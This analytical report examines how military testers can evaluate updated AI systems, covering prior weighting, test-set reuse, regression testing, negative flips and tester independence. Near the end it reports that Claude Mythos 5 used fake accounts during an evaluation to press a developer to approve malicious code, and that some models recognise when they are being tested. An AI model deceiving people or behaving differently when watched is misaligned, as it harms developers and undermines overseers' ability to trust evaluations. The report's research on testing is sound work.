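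The developers know most about the change, but both they and the programme office, which pays for the test, gain from a high weight on the earlier results because it means fewer test missions. The National Research Council warned in 2006 that Bayesian methods offer "considerable opportunities for abuse" in the use of prior information, and called for oversight and documentation. This risk is a strong reason to let the operational test agency choose the weight. The developer could describe in writing what it changed, and the agency could then fix the weight and record its reasons before anyone flies the new version. If the agency waited for the first results, it would come under pressure to pick a weight that let the system pass.

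Analysts can also show how much the result depends on the choice of weight by repeating the analysis with several fixed weights, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* suggests. In *Reliability Growth* (2015), a National Research Council panel on military reliability testing advised testers to separate "demonstrated results", observed directly in an operational test, from "inferred estimates", which depend on a model whose assumptions need checking. Congress would then read that the new version had flown five missions without a failure, and separately that its failure rate was below 10 per cent if one accepted a weight of 0.8.

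*Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes methods that give each earlier source of evidence its own weight. After the recogniser is retrained on snow scenes, a tester might give the 18 desert missions a weight of 0.8 and drop the 12 snow missions altogether. The desert missions would then count as about 14, with a bound of 19 per cent, and the testers would have no evidence about snow until they flew there again. The 0.8 weight assumes that retraining on snow has left the recogniser's desert answers mostly unchanged.

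### Weapons bought in stages

A 1998 National Research Council panel looked at the same problem for conventional weapons. It read the services' evaluation reports and found that most gave averages and percentages and compared them with the requirements. Testers rarely combined operational results with other data, except when they estimated reliability by adding developmental test hours to operational ones.

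The panel thought it was a mistake simply to add together the results of the two kinds of test. Different things fail in each, so the total often gives a strongly biased estimate. The panel recommended methods that allow for differences in the test conditions and in the objects under test, and it wanted analysts to justify each combination in detail. It was more hopeful about combining results on reliability than on effectiveness, which it thought was more specific to each system. That is discouraging for a recogniser, because most of its failures are wrong answers, which count against its effectiveness.

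The National Research Council panel combined failure records for the air conditioning on 13 Boeing 720 aircraft to estimate each aircraft's failure rate. The observed rates ran from about 3 to almost 17 failures per 1,000 hours, but the aircraft with the lowest rate had only two failures in 623 hours, so much of the spread is due to chance. A statistical method that pulls each aircraft's rate towards the group average gave about 8.5 for the lowest and 13.5 for the highest. Such estimates usually predict new data better than the raw rates do, but they depend on the 13 aircraft being essentially alike. The panel noted that slightly different designs of air conditioning might call for other assumptions. Successive versions of an AI model are different designs by definition, and nobody knows beforehand how different they are.

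The panel also found practical obstacles. There was no archive of test data, few testers had the statistical training, and some believed the law barred them from using developmental results in an operational evaluation. Analysts sometimes had only two months to process all the data from a test.

By 2006 the Pentagon preferred to buy complex systems in planned stages, each with new capabilities, an approach it called evolutionary acquisition. The leading example was the Army's Future Combat System. A committee of the National Research Council concluded that full operational tests would be practical only at stages with major upgrades or substantial new capabilities. Between those stages, testers would have to rely on developmental tests of components and on limited checks of how the parts worked together, made as realistic as necessary.

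The committee gave a worked example of how old data could reduce the new testing. Suppose a system's performance depends on the weather and the time of day:

performance = β0 + β1 × rain + β2 × night + random error,

where "rain" and "night" are 1 when they apply and 0 otherwise. The next stage adds night vision. The engineers expect this to change β2 and leave β1 alone. The testers therefore keep the old estimate for rain, treat the old estimate for night as much less certain, and fly most of the new trials after dark.

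This method works well if the engineers know which part of the performance the change affects. The National Research Council committee wrote that if the relationship changes arbitrarily, "there is no linkage to borrow information from earlier stages of development". Night vision is a separate piece of equipment, and engineers can reason about what it does in the rain. A retrained model has no such separate part, so its answers in the rain may change too. The method suits a new radio or camera mount on the drone much better than a new model. For a retrained model, the best argument for a high weight is a direct comparison of the two versions on the same cases.

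The committee's advice about major upgrades raises a similar difficulty. It suits hardware, where a small design change usually has a small effect, but in a learned model small adjustments can add up to a large change in behaviour, as they did in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Progress since then has been slow. The committee asked the service test agencies for a pilot study on a few systems. It knew of one earlier attempt. In the 1990s, the Air Force's operational testers tried to gather all the test and exercise results for a B-1B bomber upgrade in a single software model, but the programme ended early. In 2015 the National Research Council still said that formally combining developmental and operational data posed "difficult research problems" that people had explored in only a few cases.

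The 2015 study also includes an example, from Paul Ellner of an Army analysis agency, in which two tests of one vehicle gave very different results. In the developmental test, the vehicle stood still and ran on power from the base, and contractor technicians operated it. The turret accounted for 8 per cent of the failure rate. When analysts reweighted these results to match the planned missions, the turret's share rose to 23.9 per cent. In the operational test, soldiers drove the vehicle on its own power, and the turret's share was 60.4 per cent. This kind of reweighting, which worked for the invented recogniser in snow, closed less than a third of the gap here because it cannot account for a stress that was missing from the first test.

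The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), written by a partnership of universities for the Pentagon test office, takes up the Bayesian approach. It recommends using the results of each test as a prior for the next, with less weight if the system or its environment has changed. The researchers compared several ways of doing this on reliability data for the Army's Stryker armoured vehicles. Combining the data helped, but the results were defensible only with careful assumptions. The researchers saw promise for AI systems too, and asked for more worked examples of the problems that military testers face. Stryker reliability is an easier case than a retrained model, since the vehicle is much the same from one test to the next.

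### Wear on a test set

Missions are expensive, so the testers of a recogniser will probably also keep a set of labelled photographs and try every version on it, which costs almost nothing. But the developers learn from the scores, so the set gradually becomes a worse guide to how the recogniser performs on other photographs.

Suppose the file holds n = 1,000 photographs, chosen at random from the conditions of use. For a single version, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the measured accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one. If the testers want the guarantee to hold for k versions at once, the margin is

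ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n ).

This gives a margin of about 6 points for 50 versions and about 7 for 1,000. The margin grows slowly because k appears inside a logarithm. By this calculation, the testers could use the same file for decades.

But the formula assumes that the developers chose all their versions without seeing any scores. If they adapt each version to the scores of earlier ones, the error can grow far faster, in the worst case like √(k/n). *The Ladder* (2015), a paper by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt about machine learning competitions, describes a simple attack that produces this growth.

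Suppose the recogniser has to label each vehicle hostile or friendly, and half are hostile. A developer submits a list of random guesses for the test photographs, which by luck will score a little above or below 50 per cent. If it scores below, the developer reverses every answer, which puts it above. After many such lists, the developer takes a majority vote among them for each photograph. Each list is now right slightly more often than chance on these photographs, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 50 lists and 1,000 photographs, the vote scores about 57 per cent. With 500 lists it scores about 71 per cent. Its accuracy on any other photographs is still 50 per cent, because the labels are random guesses, so the test score is wrong by about 21 points. The formula for versions chosen without feedback allows an error of 7.

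No serious contractor would submit random guesses, but a team that keeps only the adjustments that raise the score is doing a milder form of the same thing without intending to cheat.

Testers could avoid this problem by using new photographs for each version, but they would have to collect far more of them. Splitting the 1,000 photographs among 50 versions would leave only 20 for each, and a margin of error that held for all 50 versions at once would be more than 40 points. Collecting more is difficult if the subject is an enemy vehicle that few people have photographed.

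### Limiting what developers learn

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). A holdout is a set of cases that the developers do not train on. The testers score each version on both the training cases and the holdout, then compare the two scores after adding a little random noise. If the scores are close, the testers report only the training score, so the developers learn almost nothing about the holdout. If the scores are far apart, the model has probably fitted peculiarities of its training cases, and the testers report the holdout score with some noise added. They can report holdout scores only a fixed number of times before they need a new holdout.

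The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any one record. A developer who cannot tell how a particular photograph affected the score cannot tune the model to that photograph.

Dwork and colleagues tried the reusable holdout on artificial data with random labels, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent. They built a classifier from the variables that seemed useful in both the training set and the holdout, which had 10,000 cases. With 500 variables, the classifier appeared to be about 63 per cent accurate on an ordinary holdout, while the accuracy reported by the reusable one stayed close to 50 per cent.

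Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is simpler. The testers announce a new score only if it beats the best earlier score by a set margin, and otherwise repeat that one. Most of the random lists in the attack would then get the same reply, so the developer could not tell the lucky ones from the unlucky ones.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small files. Ignoring constant factors, its possible error grows as (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 1,000 photographs (n) and 50 versions (k), this is 0.22, the same as √(k/n). The Ladder's advantage appears with heavy use. At 5,000 submissions its figure is still only 0.25, while √(k/n) exceeds 2 and guarantees nothing. A military programme that updates monthly would take four years to reach 50 versions, although its developers might submit many trial models for each release.

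Neither remedy fully suits operational testing, because testers are supposed to tell developers what went wrong. If they report that the recogniser misses white vehicles under trees, the engineers can fix the fault, but the photographs that revealed it are no longer a fair test. The testers could disclose some failures in full, retire and replace those cases, and give only a filtered score on the rest. They could not use the Ladder's rule in the official report, because a version that had become worse would get the previous best score, and the Secretary and Congress would not learn of the decline. All of this also assumes that the developers do not have the photographs.

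### How much wear happens in practice

The worst case seems to be rare. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues checked two of the most heavily used image benchmarks. Researchers had spent years comparing models on the same test images and building on whatever scored well, which is the kind of feedback that, in theory, can lead to the worst case. Recht and colleagues collected new test images by following the original procedures, then ran existing models on them.

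Accuracy was lower on new images than on old ones, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and by 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. The study attributed the fall to the new images being slightly harder. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost most of their lead on the new ones. Instead, the ranking stayed almost the same, and a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new.

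Competitions on the website Kaggle provide similar evidence. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and the organisers rank them at the end on another part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Horia Mania and colleagues offered a partial explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand similar models on the same data carries much less risk of overfitting than testing a thousand unrelated ones. Successive versions of one military recogniser would probably be even more alike.

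The reassurance is weaker for small tests. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images and CIFAR-10 has 10,000, while an operational test may have 30 missions. A contractor awaiting a production decision also has more reason than an academic to optimize for the score. Still, the benchmark results suggest that testers should worry less about reusing a test than about whether its cases resemble actual use. When researchers tried to reproduce the ImageNet test, they chose slightly different photographs, and every model lost at least 11 points. Moving a unit to another theatre changes the images its system has to process far more than the new ImageNet photographs differed from the originals.

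## Regression testing for software and for learned models

When developers deliver a new version of the recogniser, the testers can run it on the cases the old version was tested on and see which results change. Software engineers have checked updates this way for decades and call it regression testing. With ordinary software, they can often show that an update cannot affect the results of most old tests and rerun only the rest, but they cannot show this for a retrained model.

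### How ordinary regression testing works

A stored test pairs an input with the output that the program's specification requires. In 1997 Rothermel and Harrold, in *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, set out the typical procedure:

1. Engineers select the old tests that the change might affect.
2. They run these tests on the new version and compare the outputs with the required ones.
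3. They write new tests for any part of the change that the old tests do not reach.
4. They run the new tests.
5. They store the old and new tests together, with a record of what each one exercises, for use after the next change.

To select tests, engineers need to know which lines of the program each test executes. A tool records this while the tests run on the old version. When a line changes, the engineers look up the tests that executed it.

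Rothermel and Harrold's example is a small program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file; a file with a negative number, which should produce an error message; and a file containing 1, 2 and 3, which should give 2. If an engineer changes only what the program does after an error, only the second test runs the new code. The other two run the same instructions as before, so the engineer doesn't need to repeat those tests.

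Large projects save a lot of work by running only the tests relevant to a change. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a count across 13,961 sets of changes in which only about 8 to 17 per cent of the tests were relevant to a typical change.

### When it is safe to skip tests

A selection method is safe if it never leaves out a stored test that could reveal a fault in the new version. Rothermel and Harrold proved that their method is safe as long as engineers change only the code. Under that condition, a test that runs the same instructions on the same machine with the same data must give the same result. The proof no longer applies if someone also replaces the compiler, and a compiler bug was one of the causes of Claude's decline in 2025. Even a safe selection will miss a fault that none of the stored tests could reveal.

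Engineers often accept a small risk of skipping a test that a change affects. In Python, the same name can refer to different pieces of code depending on what is running, which makes it hard to trace a change's effects. Wang and colleagues built a cautious tool, which generally assumes that a test using a name could reach any code with that name. On 500 changes to ten real projects, it skipped about 70 per cent of the test files and missed an affected test in only two of the changes. A rival tool that traced whole files kept every affected test in 77 per cent of the changes.

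AI coding agents mostly select old tests without tracing. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), they usually ask a language model which tests relate to an edit. The model may leave out the only test that would have caught a fault.

### Retraining can change any answer

Because retraining can affect the label on any photograph, engineers following the ordinary rule would have to select every test. Tracing still works for the system's conventional software, such as the code that draws vehicles on a map, as long as the change does not alter the model's input.

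Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems*, conclude that for a retrained component "safety becomes an empirical property". Testers cannot prove that a shortcut in retesting will never miss a regression, so they have to measure how often it does. The researchers used simulated robots that carry out a task in four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place), each with its own learned module. They replaced one module at a time and reran the whole task. In a task where two arms fit a peg into a hole, including one unusually good module changed the success rate by up to 52 percentage points. Measuring how differently the modules behaved did not identify the one that had this effect.

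The team then tried testing each new module by itself and rerunning the whole task only when the result was close. Over 48 decisions, this shortcut matched the reference verdict 39 times, compared with 36 for always rerunning the whole task, and needed half as much testing. A difference of three decisions on one simulated task is weak evidence. The robots were also easier to test than a large recogniser or language model, which does not divide into modules that testers can try separately.

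### The same version can pass and then fail

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. An agent, a model that takes several steps and uses tools, also works with files and websites that change between runs. The same test may therefore pass once and fail the next time without any change to the system, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) note in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that outputs can vary even with the deliberate randomness turned off.

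An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on each of 50 scenarios fails about five of them in one run of the suite. A second run of the same version also produces about five failures, mostly on different scenarios, so four or five scenarios that passed the first time now fail. A tester who treated each of these as a regression would reject an update even if it had changed nothing.

Testers can remove some of the variation by storing the model's replies and the tools' results during a run, then replaying some of them while running the rest of the system afresh. Chawla and Koul (2026) used this method in *Chronicle* to turn six recorded failures into tests, which failed on faulty code and passed on corrected code every time. However, six failures is a small sample, and the model's replies were simulated. The method suits changes to the software around a model. Recorded replies can't be used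 to test a new model, because testers need to see the new model's own replies.

### When there is no single right answer

Testers can check a model's label for a photograph of a vehicle if somebody knows what the vehicle was. Intelligence summaries and target rankings are harder to check, because a summary can have many acceptable wordings and two experienced officers may rank the same targets differently. A test that compared each new summary word for word with a stored one would report a failure every time the phrasing changed.

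*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that regulated industries keep a fixed set of test cases and rerun it after any change to the model or its prompts, or a major change to its documents. Testers compare the results with earlier ones to find broken rules, such as new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaked private data. Having human experts check thousands of pages of text is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as the grader.

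*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared language models acting as judges with a tool that runs the code each tested model writes and checks whether it gives the required results. On one pair of similar models, the tool was more accurate and more consistent than the judges. Testers can do the same for a military system that writes code or calculates a route, but nobody can run an intelligence summary to see whether it is right.

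Errors by the grader can look like changes in the system. If a grader misjudges 2 answers in every 100 at random, then comparing two versions that are equally right on every one of 1,000 cases will show about 20 new errors and about 20 repairs. Testers can limit the problem by using the same version of the grader throughout and checking changed verdicts by hand.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe two methods that do not require known correct answers. In metamorphic testing, the tester alters an input in a way that should not matter, such as slightly darkening a photograph, and checks that the label stays the same. A recogniser that gave every image the same wrong label would still pass. In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two versions and looks for differences in their outputs. These differences show which cases need a human judge, but the method misses any error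 that both versions make.

### Counting negative flips

When the right answers are known, testers can count negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026) report in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that Yan and colleagues worked on negative flips in image recognition in 2021, and that Xie and colleagues extended the idea to language processing the same year.

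Suppose both versions of the recogniser label the same 1,000 photographs, and accuracy rises from 90 to 92 per cent:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 40 |

The update fixed 60 errors and made 40 new ones. The negative flip rate is

negative flips / all cases = 40 / 1,000 = 4 per cent.

Sheng and Lu instead divide by the 900 cases that the old version got right, which gives 4.4 per cent. A test report has to state which figure it uses.

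McNemar's test estimates whether the improvement could be luck. It ignores the 900 photographs on which the versions were both right or both wrong. If the versions were equally accurate overall, each of the other 100 would be as likely to be a repair as a new error, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

(60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4, which gives p ≈ 0.046.

So a split at least this uneven would occur by chance slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. An exact form of the test, which Qin and colleagues used for their robots, gives 5.7 per cent. The two forms fall on opposite sides of the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the agency should choose between them before it sees the results.

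McNemar's test compares only the totals. It would show no difference for an update that fixed 40 errors and made 40 new ones, but a unit relying on the 40 broken cases would notice the change. The new errors may also be concentrated. Suppose 100 of the photographs show a particular missile launcher, the old version recognised 90 of them, and all 40 negative flips are among those 90. If the update fixed none of the other ten, the new version recognises only 50 of the 100 launchers, even though its overall score has gone up.

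Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups of related cases. Some answers change in almost every update, so a single changed answer is weak evidence that the model has become worse, and the overall score can hide a serious loss on one group.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Running both versions on the same cases also makes a real decline easier to detect. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 90 to 85 per cent, and the testers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If they try each version on its own random sample, they need

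n ≈ 7.85 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680 cases per version.

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. If both versions run the same cases, the number depends on how many outcomes differ. With 9 per cent different, made up of 7 per cent negative flips and 2 per cent repairs, the testers need

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.09 / 0.05² ≈ 280 cases.

Testing both versions on the same photographs reduces the number of cases needed because the versions are similar. Most photographs are easy for both or hard for both, so a shared set keeps chance differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. If the versions' errors were unrelated, 22 per cent of the outcomes would differ and the testers would need about 690 cases. Random variation between runs also makes more outcomes differ, which increases the number of cases needed.

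Repeating each case helps with that variation but is expensive. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs of each scenario. A suite of 50 scenarios needs 5,000 runs, or $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15. Bhardwaj suggests stopping early once the evidence is clear and allowing three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. In his experiments, early stopping reduced the number of runs by 78 per cent. He tested his own tool on three scenarios, so the saving may be smaller elsewhere. The inconclusive verdict is a good idea in any case, because a test that finds no significant decline may have been too small to detect one.

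Testers can run hundreds of stored photographs or simulated flights through both versions, but they cannot repeat a live mission exactly, because the weather, the crew and the opposing force all vary. With 30 separate live missions for each version, testers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90 to about 60 per cent. They have to rely on the stored photographs and simulated flights to detect smaller declines.

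### What updates have broken

Recent measurements suggest that updates regularly cause new failures while improving average performance. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studied a coding agent that repairs faults in real software. It sorted the agent's tasks into groups of roughly 5 to 20 and counted the groups in which more tasks failed after a change.

| Change to the agent | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after | Groups that got worse |
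|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced by Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First revision of the instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second revision of the instructions | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

These groups are so small that one extra failure counts as a decline, so some of the declines are probably due to chance. In the third row, the model stayed the same and the revision mainly concerned how the agent should hand in finished work, but the agent's success rate fell by almost six points. Testers would have missed this decline under a policy that required a regression test only after retraining.

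Sheng and Lu studied six updates of smaller open models and found negative flips in multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. On one programming test, the old models solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the new ones failed 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu also tested signals for predicting which cases would flip. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions, and comparing the two models' word probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code, but no signal was best for every type of task. Testers therefore have no reliable way to run only the cases that an update is likely to break.

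Running each version once does not reliably show which answers changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of the Llama model 2,000 questions, ten times each. A single run marked 329 questions as changed, but the repeated runs showed no reliable change in 83 of them. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model's chance of a right answer had shifted. Elsewhere the paper gives a total higher than 425, so the figure for missed questions is rough. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the new version did worse in physics.

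An older study by Ma and colleagues, which used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to identify abusive comments, shows how much the choice of test cases matters. One update raised average accuracy by about 12 per cent on comments from a general website and lowered it by about 17 per cent on discussions between programmers. Across all the updates, about 11 per cent of answers went from right to wrong. In almost two thirds of these cases, the model had given the same answer in all 20 repeated runs. A tester who rechecked only the answers that varied between runs would have missed most of the regressions.

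Developers can reduce negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including training the new model partly to imitate the old one, combining several models, and keeping the old model to answer some cases. Xie and colleagues began with a strict limit on the negative flip rate but relaxed it to make training practical. According to Cacioli, a later method cut negative flips by up to 40 per cent, so testers would still have to find most of them.

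None of these studies involved a military system, and many of the models were small or are now old. The exact rates will not apply to a battlefield recogniser, but there too a higher average score should be poor evidence that everything that used to work still does.

### What stored tests leave out

Even a large and well-graded regression suite covers only situations that somebody has already thought of or encountered, and a mission adds new uses and the actions of the crew and the enemy. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that models are unpredictable, sensitive to small changes in input and updated rapidly, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests.

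A unit may start using the recogniser for something new, such as counting boats in a harbour. The suite will give the same good result as before, because its stored photographs show only vehicles on land. With a language model, a staff officer can start a new use just by asking a new kind of question, and the testers may never hear of it.

The suite also leaves out the crew, whose habits can make the system perform worse after an update that improves the model. Suppose that 80 of the old recogniser's 100 errors occur in snow and 20 in clear weather. The crew has learned to check every answer in snow, where it catches three quarters of the errors, and to check nothing in clear weather. So 20 errors in snow and 20 in clear weather reach the commander. The update then fixes 60 errors, all in snow, and introduces 40 new ones, all in clear weather. With the same habits, the crew now lets through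 5 errors in snow and 60 in clear weather. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 per cent, but the number of errors reaching the commander has risen from 40 to 65.

A regression report that listed the negative flips by weather would have shown the testers which weather conditions to examine. They would still have to watch a crew use the new version to find out how quickly the crew notices the change and adjusts.

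The stored photographs show only how the enemy behaved on the day they were taken. If its crews have since replaced white netting with inflatable decoys, a new version can pass every netting case and still send missiles at the decoys. The testers can add decoys to the suite once they have photographs and know which vehicles were real, but by then the enemy may be trying something else. In an operational test, people playing the enemy can see that their first trick has failed and try another the same afternoon.

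## What independence requires when the system under test is AI

When Congress created the Pentagon test office in 1983, it was mainly concerned with who would write the test report and who could suppress it. Testers of an AI system also need test cases the developers have never seen, access to the model and its training data, and staff who can interpret what they find, none of which an independent reporting line guarantees.

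Independence can be split into six parts. American law secures some of them for operational testers, while others depend on Pentagon policy or on what a company agrees to in a contract.

| Part of independence | What secures it for US operational testers |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Law: the Director reports to the Secretary, and Congress receives the same text |
| Budget | Partly law: the Secretary must request enough money for the Director's office, but each weapon's programme pays for its own test |
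| Control of test design | Law: for major programmes, the Director approves the plan and decides how many items to test, and the developer may not help choose the criteria |
| Custody of test data | Pentagon policy |
| Access to the system | Law for the department's own records, contracts for a company's models and training data |
| Expertise | Partly law, which lets the Director hire research centres, and partly Pentagon policy |

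The law is strongest on the parts of independence that mattered for the Sergeant York. Access and secrecy mattered little then. The Army had the guns and could fire them whenever it liked, and even if Ford Aerospace had known every detail of the test plan, its gun would still have been unable to reach a helicopter six kilometres away. With AI, testers may have only an account on a company's servers, and developers who know the test photographs for an image recogniser can train the model on them.

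### Who sees which data

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 contains the rules on custody but does not cover generative AI. It divides the data for an AI model into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it, and nobody may use it to evaluate operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | Developers use it to check how well the model is learning and to adjust the training settings | Yes |
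| Test | Developers and testers use it to measure what the model can do once training is complete | Yes |
| Independent test | Testers use it to measure operational performance on cases new to the model | No |

Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both evaluate the model the same way. If the contractor reports 91 per cent and the agency gets 86 per cent on the same photographs, they are probably running different versions or settings, and they can correct this before anyone flies a mission.

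The independent test set may not share any cases with the other three. Testers build it from existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defence planning. They have to allow for faulty inputs and include conditions that differ from the training data. The cases may be real or computer-generated. The department expects the set to grow, and programmes should describe that growth in their test plans.

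A modest overlap with the training data can change a verdict. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 photographs in the testers' file are also in the training set. The recogniser gets 99 per cent of these right, because it has already learned their labels, but only 80 per cent of the other 800. The testers would measure

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.838,

or almost 84 per cent. If the requirement is 82 per cent, the recogniser passes, although it would fail on new photographs.

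The ban on using the same cases for training and testing does not cover near-copies. A drone's camera may take two different pictures of the same lorry within a second, and a model trained on one will probably get the other right. Testers can avoid this problem by choosing flights and places that do not appear in the training data, as long as they know when and where the developers took their pictures. The department requires the programme manager to give testers the training data and its records, which would let them check. It also suggests judging the adequacy of a test partly by how far the test data differ from the training data, which can't be calculated without both sets.

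The manual is vaguer about who looks after the test data. The programme manager must work with the operational test agency and the live-fire testers to establish a "trusted agent", who helps develop and maintain the test sets. The testers then coordinate with this agent to withhold data for the independent test. The glossary doesn't define "trusted agent", so a manager could presumably appoint somebody from the programme office or another contractor. That person would know what is in the independent set while working for people who want the system to pass. It would be safer if the agent answered to the test agency and were allowed to give the developers only the shared set.

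The wording could also cause disputes. The department tells developers and testers to share "test datasets" in one paragraph, but tells testers to withhold them in another. The second paragraph presumably means the independent sets, but if a contract copied the language, developers and testers could disagree about what the developer may see.

Somebody also has to divide scarce data between developers and testers. If an intelligence service has only 300 photographs of a new missile launcher, the developers will want all of them for training. Keeping back 100 for the testers would probably make the recogniser somewhat worse, and testing on 100 photographs guarantees only that the measured accuracy is within about 14 percentage points of the true accuracy, compared with about 4 for 1,000 photographs. Synthetic pictures could fill the gap, but if developers and testers generate them with the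 same software, any mistake in how it draws the launcher will appear in both the training and test data, and the testers will not notice it.

For systems on the Pentagon test office's oversight list, the Director reviews and approves exceptions to these rules. This safeguard prevents a programme manager who is short of data from giving the independent set to the developers without approval. However, the rules are department policy, and a later manual could drop them without a vote in Congress.

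### Access through contracts

The department requires programme managers to make the developer's datasets, the trained models and the necessary data rights available to the programme's test group, which must include experts in AI. Whether a manager can actually do this depends on the contract. The operational testers work with the manager on what the contract should ask for, including:

- access to the network and computers on which the developer keeps track of versions
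- the training and validation data
- the models themselves, including their parameters
- the training methods and settings, in enough detail to evaluate the developer's own performance results
- documents on safety, and software that imitates the system

With all of this, testers could retrain the recogniser themselves, check the developer's figures and see exactly what an update had changed. But the programme manager negotiates the contract, and testers only advise on it. A company may charge a great deal for its training data or refuse to provide it. If the manager signs before consulting the testers, the contract may not cover access.

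GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which examined 13 purchases at the Department of Defense and three other agencies, helps explain why such access is hard to get. The government can obtain data rights when it pays for at least part of the development, and the extent of those rights can depend on how much of the development it paid for. Companies have mostly developed their AI models with their own money, and industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models of 2024. Presidential orders in the spring of 2025 also directed agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, which pushes them towards models they are likely to have few rights to.

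GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, so an official who had won good terms on data rights or testing had no regular way to share the wording with others. The Department of Defense agreed to change its policy.

### When the vendor keeps the model

Officials told GAO that they buy some AI as a service, with the vendor supplying capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis. The customer often never receives the model's weights (its parameters), so testers send inputs to the vendor's servers and get answers back. They can count the errors, but they cannot search the training data to see whether it contains their test cases, or keep a copy of the model to test again next year.

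Testers also have to trust the vendor about which version gave the answer. But if the government has the weights on its own computers, testers can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and confirm that the fielded model is the one they tested. The hash would not change if only the surrounding software changed. For example, the routing and compiler faults that made Claude worse in 2025 would have left it the same.

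Testing through a vendor's servers also puts the test set's independence at risk, because the tester has to send the vendor each photograph. The vendor may keep the photographs, and its engineers may study them to find out why the model failed, or add customers' inputs to the next round of training. If either happens, the test set is no longer independent, even if nobody intended to cheat. The vendor does not need the testers' labels for this, because its engineers can often label the pictures themselves. The photographs may also reveal which enemy vehicles the armed forces are most worried about.

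A contract can forbid the vendor to keep test inputs or train on them, but testers would find it hard to check the vendor's compliance from outside. Running the model on a government-controlled network is safer, provided the vendor's staff cannot read what passes through it.

Testers could also look for leaks statistically. They might divide 1,000 photographs at random into two halves and run only one half on the first version. They would then run both halves on the next version. If that version's accuracy is about 85 per cent, chance alone would rarely make the half it had already seen score higher by more than

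1.96 × √( 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 500 ) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points. A larger gap would suggest that the developers had learned from the exposed photographs. The check would miss a small leak, and it works only once, because by then both halves have been on the vendor's servers.

### Government evaluators of commercial models

Government institutes and private organisations outside the armed forces have also begun to test commercial models. They mostly look for dangers such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so their results cannot replace watching a staff officer use the model to rank targets. But they face the same problems of access and custody as military testers.

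Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, so its reporting line and budget do not depend on the companies whose models it tests. During one of its evaluations in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they examined, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because those models were aware of the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that some models can recognise a test, and a good result from such a model is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

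The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after public release.

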